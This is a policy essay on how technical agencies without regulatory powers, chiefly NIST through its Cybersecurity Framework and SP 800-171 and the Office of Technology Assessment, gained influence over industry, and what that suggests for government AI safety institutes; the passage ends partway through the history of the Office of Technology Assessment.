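# Technical agencies that influenced industry without regulatory powers, and what they teach AI safety institutes

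## Technical agencies that cannot compel, and how their influence is judged

A non-regulatory technical agency is a public or publicly backed expert body that measures, tests, advises or writes standards, but cannot impose binding rules or penalties on firms. One example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, took its present name in 1988, and is part of the Commerce Department. NIST maintains the country's reference measurements, calibrates instruments, and publishes guidance on subjects from weighing scales to computer security. It cannot fine anyone for ignoring that guidance, but many firms, regulators and courts treat its work as the standard. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes on much the same model. Whether these institutes can expect similar deference depends on how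 the older agencies gained their influence.

### What a regulator has that these agencies lack

The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *Organizational Variety in Regulatory Governance*, describes regulation as a control system with three parts: a standard, a way to detect departures from it, and a way to correct them. In an ordinary regulatory agency, these are rule-making, monitoring and enforcement. Scott suggests the label "full regulators" for bodies that do all three on their own. Many bodies do only one or two and depend on other organisations for the rest.

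An agency without the power to compel is less unusual than it sounds. Outside the United States, a single agency seldom holds every regulatory power, because legislatures tend to make the rules and courts tend to impose the sanctions. In the 13th century, English legislation governed the price and quality of bread but left private parties to monitor compliance and go to court. Regulatory powers also don't depend on being a public body. Private self-regulators in advertising often set rules, monitor for breaches and enforce the rules under a contract among their members.

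In Scott's terms, a non-regulatory technical agency may write the standard and do much of the measuring, but someone else has to make the standard binding and punish breaches. This doesn't determine how much the agency matters, since Scott also points out that some formally powerful organisations have little impact in their domain, while weaker ones achieve a lot with limited powers.

### AI safety institutes

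An AI safety institute is a government technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without regulatory powers. The British prime minister announced the first on 26 October 2023, according to the technology secretary's letter to the House of Lords, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had announced that April. The United States announced an institute within NIST in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

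*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together as technical government bodies with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central activity is the safety evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do in risky areas such as cyber attack or biological misuse. Their research, work on standards and cooperation with other governments grow out of that testing. The number of institutes that have followed depends on which organisations are included. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) counts seven after the British one, while *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

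The British and US AI safety institutes have been renamed, but their legal position has changed less. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its remit is still voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The model for those agreements dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the memoranda.

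The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not designate any AI system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The European Union's AI Office has a safety unit that does similar work, but the office can also demand information from model providers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, *AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). One body can therefore both test and enforce, and the UK chose not to give its institute enforcement powers.

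Most governments gave their AI safety institutes no regulatory powers, partly so that the institutes could work quickly. Araujo and colleagues think that the institutes gained from being small, expert and free of the procedures that come with legal authority, and that lacking powers kept them out of some political fights. Trust was another reason. The Tony Blair Institute's joint position paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), likened the British institute to NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and argued that making it a regulator would undermine its standing as a trusted technical body and its working relationship with industry. The science was also too young to be a good basis for licensing. The UK government conceded in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work.

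Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, gave a further reason when he rejected mandatory independent testing in December 2026. He argued that if Britain made such rules alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This argument has some force for a country that hosts few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), but much less for the United States.

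The drawback of this arrangement is that access depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days. Two months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when public and company assessments of a model differ. The government itself seems undecided about relying on voluntary cooperation. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), it had tabled a clause in October for a cyber security bill that would give it very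 broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

### Four grades of influence

People can mean different things when they call an agency influential, and much of the disagreement about these bodies arises because people use evidence for a weak claim to support a strong one. It helps to distinguish four grades of influence.

The weakest form of influence is setting the agenda, which happens when other people take up the agency's questions and categories. For example, *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems.

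Voluntary adoption shows more influence, since organisations use the agency's product without being obliged to. The British institute released Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri find that independent evaluators and several other national institutes use it.

A product becomes de facto binding when it remains voluntary in law but is hard to ignore because a buyer, court, insurer or regulator expects it. Sometimes a regulator writes the product into a rule. US rules on mammography accept an instrument as "traceable to a national standard" if NIST, or a laboratory in a proficiency programme with NIST, calibrated it. NIST has no authority over mammography clinics, but their equipment has to agree with NIST's because the Food and Drug Administration, which does have authority, requires it. *NIST in the CFR* (Martínez, Jillavenkatesa and Londoño, 2005)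 found 376 references of this general kind to NIST's products and services in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of US federal rules. The Environmental Protection Agency accounted for 198 of them and the Coast Guard for 40. Half of the 376 references concerned calibration and tracing measurements back to a national standard.

The strongest evidence of influence is a measured change in the outcomes the guidance was meant to improve, such as fewer deaths or breaches. Such evidence is thin even for famous documents. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that federal agencies had measured adoption of NIST's voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 3 of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and had identified improvements in 2.

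Evidence of one grade of influence isn't evidence of the next. A ministry needs only some drafting time to borrow a vocabulary, but a firm has to spend money to adopt a practice, so the vocabulary can spread everywhere without the practice. Adoption, in turn, is weak evidence that anyone is bound. The people who use Inspect wanted a testing tool, and their choice doesn't show what a developer will do when a test delays a product launch.

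Binding status is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. An earlier count by Martínez and a colleague found federal rules that still cited NIST publications from the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s that were no longer valid or available. A tally of citations can therefore include publications that are no longer useful.

The gap between adoption and outcomes is probably the most likely to mislead. Firms choose whether to adopt a standard, and those that do may already have been careful, so comparing them with other firms can credit the standard with differences that existed before it. The bias can also run the other way, if firms with poor records adopt the standard to deflect scrutiny. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined Responsible Care, a code of environmental conduct that the US chemical industry's trade association ran for its members. Their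 findings suggested that opportunism is a danger even in a powerful scheme, and they concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Because Responsible Care was an industry programme, the lesson applies only partly to public agencies. But any standard has the weakness King and Lenox describe if nobody checks compliance, because firms can sign up without following it.

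An agency can reach one grade of influence without passing through all the earlier ones. A published test, for example, might change what manufacturers build without any contract or law making it binding. The evidence to ask for depends on the grade being claimed: other bodies' documents for the agenda, a count of users and non-users for adoption, the text of the contract or rule for binding status, and, for outcomes, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

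### How voluntary documents become requirements

A conversion channel is a way for someone with power over a firm to turn a voluntary document into a requirement, or at least to make ignoring it damaging to the firm. There are six main channels.

- Procurement: a buyer writes the document into its contracts. US policy has long encouraged this. The 1993 revision of Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy that the Standards Portal quotes, told agencies to rely on voluntary standards in both purchasing and regulation "whenever feasible and consistent with law and regulation".
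- Statutes and regulations that cite a document, as the mammography rules do. A legislature can also tell a regulator to look to voluntary standards first. *Federal Agency Information*, a guide to US standards law, lists the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires the product safety regulator to rely on voluntary standards where feasible before it writes its own.
- Safe harbours, legal rules that protect a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard.
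- The courts' standard of care. In a negligence case a court asks whether the firm took reasonable precautions, and recognised guidance is an obvious place to look for what was reasonable.
- Insurance: an insurer asks about the standard before it offers cover, and charges more, or refuses, if the answer is no.
- Publicity: the agency or the press reports who meets the standard and who fails, and customers, investors or recruits react.

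These channels work at different times. A buyer can insist on compliance before signing, while a court acts after someone has been harmed, perhaps years later, and a firm that expects to escape notice will take the threat of legal action less seriously. Publicity is the only channel an agency can open by itself, and it works only if the audience cares.

Most of these channels also need a document precise enough to cite. Calibration is close to ideal because a laboratory either can trace its measurements to the national standard or cannot. The AI institutes' evaluations fit less well. The AI Security Institute says its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. This is scientifically honest, but it means a hospital or a bank cannot simply write "passed the institute's tests" into a contract.

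### When a firm complies

A simple condition puts the channels on one scale. A firm that cares only about money adopts a voluntary standard when

C < qM + L + I + R

where C is the cost of compliance, q the chance that buyers require it, and M the profit on the contracts at stake. L is the saving in expected liability, I the saving on insurance, and R the reputational gain. All the amounts have to cover the same period. The product qM appears because the firm doesn't know in advance whether buyers will insist, so it weighs the profit it could lose by the chance of losing it.

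In an invented example, compliance costs a firm $200,000, buyers will require it with probability 0.2, the contracts are worth $1.5 million in profit, and liability, insurance and reputation together bring $80,000. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × $1.5 million + $80,000 = $380,000, which exceeds the cost by $180,000, so the firm adopts the document. If no buyer will require compliance, q is zero and the right-hand side falls to $80,000. That is $120,000 less than the cost, so the firm does not adopt it.

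With these numbers the firm breaks even at q = 0.08, so an 8% chance that the buyer will insist on a contract clause is enough to justify compliance. This is one way a standard can spread well beyond the firms whose customers demand it. If compliance cost $400,000, however, a 20% chance would no longer be enough, because q would have to exceed about 21%.

Procurement affects q and M, courts and safe harbours affect L, insurers affect I, and publicity affects R. A statute that makes the standard compulsory changes the calculation by adding a penalty for refusing. The agency that wrote the document has little direct control over these factors, but it can lower C by writing clear guidance and supplying free tools, and raise R by publishing results.

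The condition omits at least two things. First, firms sometimes comply to avoid something worse. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes' place inside government has probably helped them negotiate access to models, because companies that refuse voluntary requests risk stronger enforcement later. That would add a term to the right-hand side, which might be large for frontier developers. Second, the condition predicts only adoption. A firm that wants the contracts has reason to keep C as small as possible, and may do so by complying only on paper.

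### Four readings and three disputes

There are four main readings of the historical record. The first is that voluntary standards become requirements when other people's contracts and laws adopt them, so an agency should write documents that others can cite. The second is that expert assessment works by changing which problems lawmakers and governments take seriously. The third, based on consumer and safety testing, is that published results move manufacturers because nobody wants to sell the lowest-ranked product. Sceptics reply that all such influence depends on the backing of law and large buyers, and ends when that backing does.

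The dispute is over three questions. The first is whether an agency's influence survives political pressure from a hostile government or from the firms it tests. The second is what the AI safety institutes have changed so far, rather than what they have published. The third is which of the conditions that helped earlier agencies succeed are missing for frontier AI, where a few companies build the models and testing methods are still new.

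## The case for voluntary standards: NIST's cybersecurity documents

The case for voluntary standards is that buyers, regulators and legislatures want to demand good practice but often lack the expertise to define it, so they adopt a definition from a body they trust and make it binding. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) made a version of this argument when it joined a letter from 50 groups asking the US Senate to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. It noted that NIST has no regulatory authority but has "a long history of successfully engaging the private sector".

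The best evidence for this view comes from two NIST documents on computer security. The Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, is a general guide to managing the risk of cyber attack. Special Publication 800-171 (SP 800-171) lists specific security requirements for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information. The Framework's vocabulary has spread widely, and several state laws reward firms for following it. Defence contracts are the strongest case of a NIST cybersecurity document binding private firms, but they mainly enforce SP 800-171. People often confuse the two documents and credit the Framework with this legal force.

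### A year of public drafting

The Framework began as a substitute for legislation. Bills to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids and water systems, failed in the 2011–2013 Congress, and the White House issued an executive order instead, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013), which President Obama signed on 12 February, gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to publish the final one. It required NIST to draw on "voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices to the fullest extent possible".

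NIST issued a request for information two weeks later, held a series of open workshops, and in October announced a 45-day public comment period, according to its official release notice, *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014). That same year, a compromised cryptographic standard damaged NIST's reputation. Version 1.0 of the framework came out on the deadline, 12 February 2014.

NIST changed the Framework in response to the consultation. The October draft had an appendix on protecting privacy and civil liberties, which commenters said "did not reflect consensus private sector practices" and might put firms off using the Framework. NIST replaced it with more general guidance, according to *NIST Releases Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. So NIST gained some of its support by dropping material that industry would not accept. That may have been a good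 trade, but an agency that needs volunteers will face the same choice repeatedly.

The executive order also prepared several of the conversion channels before NIST had written the Framework. It required officials to recommend incentives for adoption and to study whether federal purchasing should include security standards. Agencies that already regulated infrastructure had to report whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on the Framework. Congress gave NIST's role a statutory basis in December 2014 with the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act.

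### What the Framework contains

The central part of the Framework is its Core, a structured list of things that a secure organisation achieves. NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014), the text of version 1.0, sorts these outcomes under five Functions:

- Identify: know which systems, data and suppliers matter, and what threatens them.
- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as access controls and staff training.
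- Detect: notice attacks when they happen.
- Respond: contain an attack and tell the people who need to know.
- Recover: restore whatever the attack damaged.

NIST divides each Function into Categories and then Subcategories, which are short statements of a result, such as "Data-at-rest is protected". For each Subcategory, NIST lists Informative References, sections of existing standards that describe one way to achieve that result. The Core doesn't prescribe a method, and NIST states that the Core is not a checklist.

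An organisation applies the Core by writing two Profiles. The Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now, and the Target Profile records which ones it wants to achieve, given its business, legal duties and tolerance for risk. The gaps between them become a work plan. Suppose a water utility finds it has no list of the outside computer systems it depends on. It marks the Subcategory "External information systems are catalogued" as unmet in the Current Profile, includes it in the Target Profile, looks up a method in the references, and decides how urgent the job is compared with the other gaps.

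The Framework also has four Implementation Tiers, which describe how an organisation manages cyber risk overall. They run from Partial (Tier 1), where it reacts to problems case by case, to Adaptive (Tier 4), where it adjusts its practices as threats change. NIST encourages firms at Tier 1 to move up but says that the Tiers are not maturity levels. It defines success as achieving the outcomes in a firm's Target Profile, which the firm chooses itself, so the Framework doesn't hold firms to an external standard.

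NIST has revised the Framework twice. For version 1.1, published in April 2018, it drew on 105 written responses and comments from about 800 people at a workshop. It kept this version compatible with the original so that existing users could switch "with minimal or no disruption". In version 2.0, published in February 2024, NIST (2024) added a sixth Function, Govern, which covers strategy, responsibilities, oversight and supply-chain risk, and widened the intended audience from critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind. NIST also acknowledges in the new version that organisations may adopt the Framework "voluntarily and through governmental policies and mandates".

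### Why it was cheap to adopt

Firms had to learn little new to use the Framework. A company that had already organised its security around an international standard could find that standard in the Informative References, match its controls to the Subcategories, and have a Current Profile without changing how it worked. NIST also avoided competing with the bodies that wrote those standards, because firms that used the Framework still needed the standards.

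The shared vocabulary helped people who previously had trouble talking to each other. Lemos (2014), in the eWeek article *NIST Cyber-Security Framework Means Little Without Adoption*, quotes Jeff Greene, a lawyer at the security company Symantec, who called the Framework "a great lexicon" that had made it easier to talk to non-technical people. Firms can also use it with each other. A company about to store its data with a cloud provider can send a Target Profile to show what it expects, and the provider can reply with a Current Profile. The vocabulary becomes more valuable as more people use it, so early adoption tends to encourage later adoption. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on lessons for AI standards, includes the Framework among cybersecurity's main reference documents and argues more generally that a common language lets markets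 work and gives regulators a starting point.

Consultants had a financial reason to promote the Framework, since the government document was free but created paid work for security firms. IBM announced a service built around it the day after its release.

In terms of the adoption condition, NIST kept the cost of compliance, C, very low, partly by leaving out any pass mark. Without one, a buyer or a court can't easily tell a firm that has changed its practices from one that has only relabelled them. The features that helped the Framework spread therefore also make it a poor legal requirement, so most laws that use it also require something else.

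### How laws took it up

In May 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required the head of every federal agency to use the Framework to manage the agency's cyber risk and to report on that risk within 90 days. The order made a document that NIST had written for private infrastructure companies compulsory for the federal government. Because it also covered "any successor document", future versions would bind agencies without a new order.

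A year after the president ordered federal agencies to use the Framework, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security assessed 96 agencies and rated 71 of them at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the Framework, according to GAO. Private firms were under no such order, so they may well have done worse.

State safe harbours are the main legal incentive for private firms, and Ohio's was the first built around general security frameworks. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026), a comparison of these laws, traces Ohio's to a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide that exposed millions of records and led to five years of investigations. During the settlement talks, Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, kept finding that most laws required "reasonable security" but nobody could say what that meant. He asked a group of private-sector experts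 which practices firms should follow and how to get firms to follow them. The group concluded that frightening firms hadn't worked and that the state should offer them an economic reason instead.

The resulting law took effect on 2 November 2018. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a firm an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove, against tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the firm must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The right scale for the programme depends on the firm's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. The Framework provides the programme's content, and Ohio's law adds what the Framework lacks by requiring firms that want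 the defence to comply with a written programme, which gives a court something to check.

Ohio also gave NIST some continuing power. A firm must conform to the current version of its chosen framework, and has one year to catch up after a revision. NIST published version 2.0 on 26 February 2024, so a firm relying on the Framework presumably had until 26 February 2025 to adjust. The statute still uses the Framework's old title, but a court would probably treat version 2.0 as a revision of the same document. NIST thus changed what Ohio firms must do to keep a legal defence, without a vote in the Ohio legislature. This is probably the best example of the process that supporters of voluntary standards describe.

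But Ohio firms don't have to use NIST's work. The law also accepts the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards and the Critical Security Controls, a list from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Firms subject to certain federal laws, such as the health privacy law HIPAA, can qualify by meeting those laws' security rules.

Four more states have since tied protection to a recognised framework. The dates and protections below come mainly from *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

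| State | In force | What a qualifying firm gets | Place of the NIST Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | November 2018 | A defence to tort claims over a breach | One of several options |
| Utah | May 2021 | A defence to claims over security controls, breach response and notification | One of several options |
| Connecticut | October 2021 | No punitive damages, unless the firm was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | One of several options |
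| Iowa | July 2023 | A defence to tort claims over a breach | One of several options, with a minimum level of spending |
| Texas | September 2025 | No exemplary damages, for firms with fewer than 250 employees | An option for firms with 100 to 249 employees |

Iowa's law has the most demanding condition, requiring a firm to spend at least its "maximum probable loss". Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* explains this as the total possible damage multiplied by its probability. A firm facing a 3% chance of a $10 million loss would have to spend $300,000. Texas sets its requirements by firm size. Firms with 20 to 99 employees must use a basic set of the Critical Security Controls, and NIST's documents are an option only for larger firms, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*.

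Crowell & Moring list nine states with safe harbours, but not every safe harbour requires firms to follow a standard. Nevada, which has protected firms since 2010, well before Ohio, requires those that take payment cards to follow the card industry's standard and others to encrypt certain data. Oklahoma's broad law, in force since January 2026, requires "reasonable safeguards" and notice of breaches. Tennessee and Nebraska, as the National Law Review points out, protect firms from class actions whatever security programme they have, unless the firm's misconduct or gross negligence caused the incident. The liability channel can fail under such laws, because a firm that already avoids gross negligence gains little extra protection by adopting a standard.

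Even the stronger safe harbours are worth less than they appear. Curtiss describes Ohio's law as giving "effective immunity from civil lawsuits", which seems too strong. Crowell & Moring warn that firms can still be sued under these laws, and still face regulators, contract claims and duties to notify customers. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $5 million in tort damages, and the defence would work half the time. The safe harbour is then worth about $50,000 a year to the firm. That would pay for a small company to document its existing security practices, but probably not to rebuild its network.

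### Regulators and insurers

Regulators have used the Framework more loosely. In health care, H.R. 7898, which became law in January 2021, requires the health department, when deciding on penalties, to consider whether a provider had "recognized security practices" in place, including practices developed under NIST's statute. Curtiss describes the law as a way to limit providers' liabilities after a cyber attack. It resembles Ohio's law, except that the benefit comes from a federal regulator instead of a court.

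Elsewhere the connection is weaker. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, an unsigned online reference page, bank and energy regulators use the Framework as a benchmark in examinations, and New York's rules for financial firms align with NIST's concepts. The 2023 rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require public companies to describe how they manage cyber risk, and the page claims, without giving data, that most companies refer to the Framework when they do so. A company that mentions the Framework in an annual report has met a duty to disclose its process, not a duty to follow the Framework.

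A shared vocabulary hasn't led regulators to write shared rules, either. In 2026 GAO found that the SEC's requirements might duplicate or conflict with rules for particular sectors, and that federal efforts to harmonise cybersecurity regulation had made limited progress. These findings suggest that the Framework has not become the common basis for regulation its supporters hoped for.

Insurance should be a good way to spread the Framework, because an insurer loses money when a careless client suffers a breach. PolicyRisk states that a firm with ad hoc security can pay premiums 30 to 50% higher, and that insurers increasingly consider how closely firms follow the Framework. It cites no insurer and no data, so the figure deserves little weight. The Framework itself may also have little influence on insurers' decisions. An insurer can learn more by asking whether a firm requires a second login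 factor or tests its backups than by asking for its Tier, which the firm chose and nobody checked.

### SP 800-171 and the defence contracts

NIST first issued SP 800-171 in 2015 to protect controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of military equipment. Contractors keep a lot of this information on their own networks. Revision 2, which the Defense Department now uses for certification, has 110 requirements covering areas such as access control, logging and incident response. Unlike the Framework's Profiles, these requirements are the same for every firm that has to meet them.

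The Defense Department made NIST's SP 800-171 binding through its purchasing rules. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to implement the document on systems that hold covered defence information, and gave them until the end of 2017 to comply. According to GAO, the clause was in about 95% of the department's contracts by June 2020, excluding those for off-the-shelf commercial goods.

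Coverage is very high, but the figure counts contracts that contain a clause, not contractors that comply with it. For years the department relied largely on contractors' own word. In July 2019 its Inspector General reported that the department was not consistently tracking whether contractors had implemented the rules. Even though the requirement came from the world's largest buyer of arms, it was weak until someone checked compliance. A contractor that expected no check could sign the clause, put off the expensive work and still win the contract, while a competitor that did the work had higher costs.

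The threat of fraud cases gave the clause some force. Under the False Claims Act, a firm that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a private whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share. A contractor that bills the government while misstating its security may be liable. The Justice Department has settled such cases with Pennsylvania State University and the defence contractor MORSECORP. MORSECORP had reported a near-perfect score against SP 800-171 before an outside consultant scored it far lower. These cases make lying riskier, but they depend heavily on insiders coming forward, and settlements come years after the data was at risk.

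The department's longer-term answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks a firm's security before the department awards it a contract. The programme's rule took effect on 16 December 2024. PolicyRisk describes its three levels, citing the regulation. At Level 1, for firms with less sensitive contract information, the contractor assesses itself every year and a senior official affirms the result. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and requires all 110 items in SP 800-171. Some Level 2 contracts accept a self-assessment, while others require an accredited outside assessor to certify the firm every three years. At Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, the firm must also meet requirements from another NIST document, and government assessors check compliance.

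The department began requiring self-assessments in contracts in November 2025. The second phase, which adds outside certification at Level 2, was due to start in November 2026, with later phases extending the programme. If that schedule has held, outside certification has only just begun, so it is too early to judge whether it improves security.

This history supports the case for voluntary standards in one respect. The department had the legal power and technical staff to write its own requirements, yet it used NIST's and kept them when it redesigned enforcement. NIST therefore determined much of what tens of thousands of firms have to do. But it took about a decade to get from publication to routine outside checks, and each step depended on the department, which wrote the clause, set the deadline and built the certification scheme. In a market with no dominant buyer, firms could have ignored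 the same 110 requirements.

### How many organisations use the Framework

People often call the Framework the de facto standard for cybersecurity, and PolicyRisk says, without citing a source, that about half of US organisations use it. Federal agencies' surveys are much narrower. The first four surveys below come from GAO, and the hospital survey comes from GAO's running record of agencies' responses to its recommendations.

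| Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Poll sent to 145 security experts at 77 energy companies | 71% of respondents used the Framework, most of them together with the department's own model |
| Department of Homeland Security, late 2019 | 100 small and medium-sized businesses that replied to a survey of the information technology sector | 63 used it, alone or with other standards |
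| Environmental Protection Agency, to October 2021 | 264 water utilities eligible for voluntary assessments | 146 had adopted it |
| Department of Agriculture, fiscal year 2020 | Request to about 350 representatives of food and farming organisations | Too few useful replies to measure adoption |
| Department of Health and Human Services, 2023 | Hospitals that answered an outside survey | Respondents had adopted 70.7% of the Framework's content |

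The available numbers are fairly high, but people who have heard of the Framework are more likely to answer a survey about it, and utilities that volunteer for a security assessment probably care more about security than those that don't. The Homeland Security survey covered eight sectors with thousands of companies each, but no sector had more than 40 respondents. The hospital result measures how much of the Framework the responding hospitals had put in place, not the share of hospitals that use it.

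"Use" is also a loose term. A firm that borrows the five Functions as headings for a board presentation and a firm that works through every Subcategory can both say they use the Framework. The surveys make it likely that the Framework is well known and that many organisations do something with it, but they can't support a national adoption rate.

GAO credited agencies with determining adoption in 3 of 16 sectors, but none of the three is a good measure of whether private firms across a sector choose the Framework freely. In the water sector, the agency assessed volunteers. In the government facilities sector, the president had ordered agencies to use the Framework. In the defence industry, the Defense Department counted contracts with the SP 800-171 clause and then matched that document's requirements to the Framework's Functions.

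### Whether it has made anyone safer

For over a decade, GAO has been asking agencies to measure the Framework's effects. In December 2015 it found that the Department of Homeland Security had no way to tell whether its promotion of the Framework was working. In 2018 none of the 16 industry councils had measures of adoption. In 2020 GAO recommended that nine agencies collect and report improvements across their sectors. By mid-2026 it had closed seven of the nine recommendations. Energy had partly addressed its recommendation, and the Treasury's was still open.

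GAO can close a recommendation without the agency having found a benefit. It closed the one for the Department of Agriculture after the department had surveyed its sector, changed its questions and concluded that the extent of any improvement was "unknown", partly because companies were unwilling to share information. The Treasury told GAO that it had no authority to make financial institutions answer questions about the Framework. The lack of a reporting requirement makes a voluntary standard easy to accept, but it also makes the standard hard to evaluate.

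The best figures on practices come from water and defence. Water utilities that completed an initial assessment and two follow-ups reported that the share of the Framework's activities they carried out rose from 38% to 50%. The agency presented this 12-point rise as a relative increase of about 32%. Defence companies that went through the department's cyber resilience analysis more than once improved on the associated practices by an average of 42%. Both groups had repeated assessments and expert attention, so the help may have mattered more than the Framework. The figures also measure security practices, not attacks prevented.

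The Department of Homeland Security has evidence that comes closer to measuring outcomes. It scans the networks of organisations that sign up for a free service, and the average number of known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are already using) on those networks fell between April 2022 and June 2023. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it doesn't rely on organisations' accounts of their own security. But the department linked the fall to its own cybersecurity goals, which correspond to practices in the Framework, and an organisation that gets regular reports of its vulnerabilities may well fix them whatever framework it uses. There was no comparison group, so the Framework could account for anything from none to most of the improvement.

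The state safe harbours could provide a better test. They took effect at different times between 2018 and 2025, so researchers could track breaches and insurance claims before and after each state's law and compare the changes with those in states without one. The comparison would be imperfect, because large firms operate in many states and some breaches never come to light. But it would at least separate the effect of the incentive from the tendency of careful firms to adopt more standards.

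It is reasonable to think that the Framework has helped some organisations find and fix weaknesses. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 report used it at least partly, and they reported varying degrees of improvement. The Framework has not been shown to reduce breaches across the economy, and an agency that cites it as a model should expect questions about this.

### The doubts of 2014

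When the Framework came out, some security professionals expected little from it. Dave Frymier, the chief information security officer at the technology company Unisys, told Lemos that it lacked incentives and would probably not spread widely without legislation. In his view, a firm that spends more on security than its competitors is at a disadvantage because its costs are higher, whereas a legal minimum would raise everyone's costs by about the same amount.

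In its 2014 note, the law firm Crowell & Moring also asked what would count as voluntary adoption, what the incentives would be, whether the Framework would become a standard of care, and whether regulation or legislation would follow. Most of these questions now have at least a partial answer. State safe harbours and the 2021 health law created incentives. Five states now accept conformity with the Framework as one way to earn some protection after a breach, which falls short of making it the standard of care but moves in that direction. Federal agencies have had to use it since 2017. What counts as adoption is still unclear, which is one reason the surveys are so hard to interpret.

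Frymier was too pessimistic about awareness and use. Many organisations took up the Framework before any state offered them a legal benefit, probably because it was cheap and gave them a common way to describe their security. NIST had presented it from the start as a tool for regulators and customers as well as firms, and to some extent they did use it. But Frymier seems to have been right about the expensive controls, which firms usually adopt only when a buyer or a law requires them. The nearest thing to Frymier's legal minimum is the defence clause, under which every contractor holding the department's controlled information must meet the same 110 requirements. Even there, a careful firm could lose a bid to a cheaper, more careless one as long as the department accepted both firms' claims of compliance without checking them.

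## The case for expert advice to lawmakers: the US Office of Technology Assessment

Supporters of expert advice to lawmakers argue that an agency can change an industry without writing anything for firms to adopt. They say that legislators who trust the agency's analysis of a technology will write better laws about it, which firms must then obey. The main American example is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress from 1974 to 1995. This route to influence has more steps than NIST's. Members of Congress had to get a report in time, the report had to affect their votes, and the resulting law had to change what firms did. OTA became very good at earning trust, but there is less evidence that its reports changed laws, and Congress still eliminated it when looking for something to cut.

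### An office that belonged to Congress

Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces OTA to two worries of the 1960s. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House science subcommittee, wanted early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. Other members mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch, because the agencies that proposed large technical programmes also supplied the experts who testified for them. Critics in industry feared regulation and called the idea "technology arrestment", so Daddario and his allies increasingly presented the office as a source of information for Congress.

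Members were also wary of creating a rival. The original bill let the president appoint four members of the governing board, and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven of its eleven votes. Brooks persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress instead. The House then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with 76 Republicans in favor and 79 against, and President Nixon signed it in October 1972.

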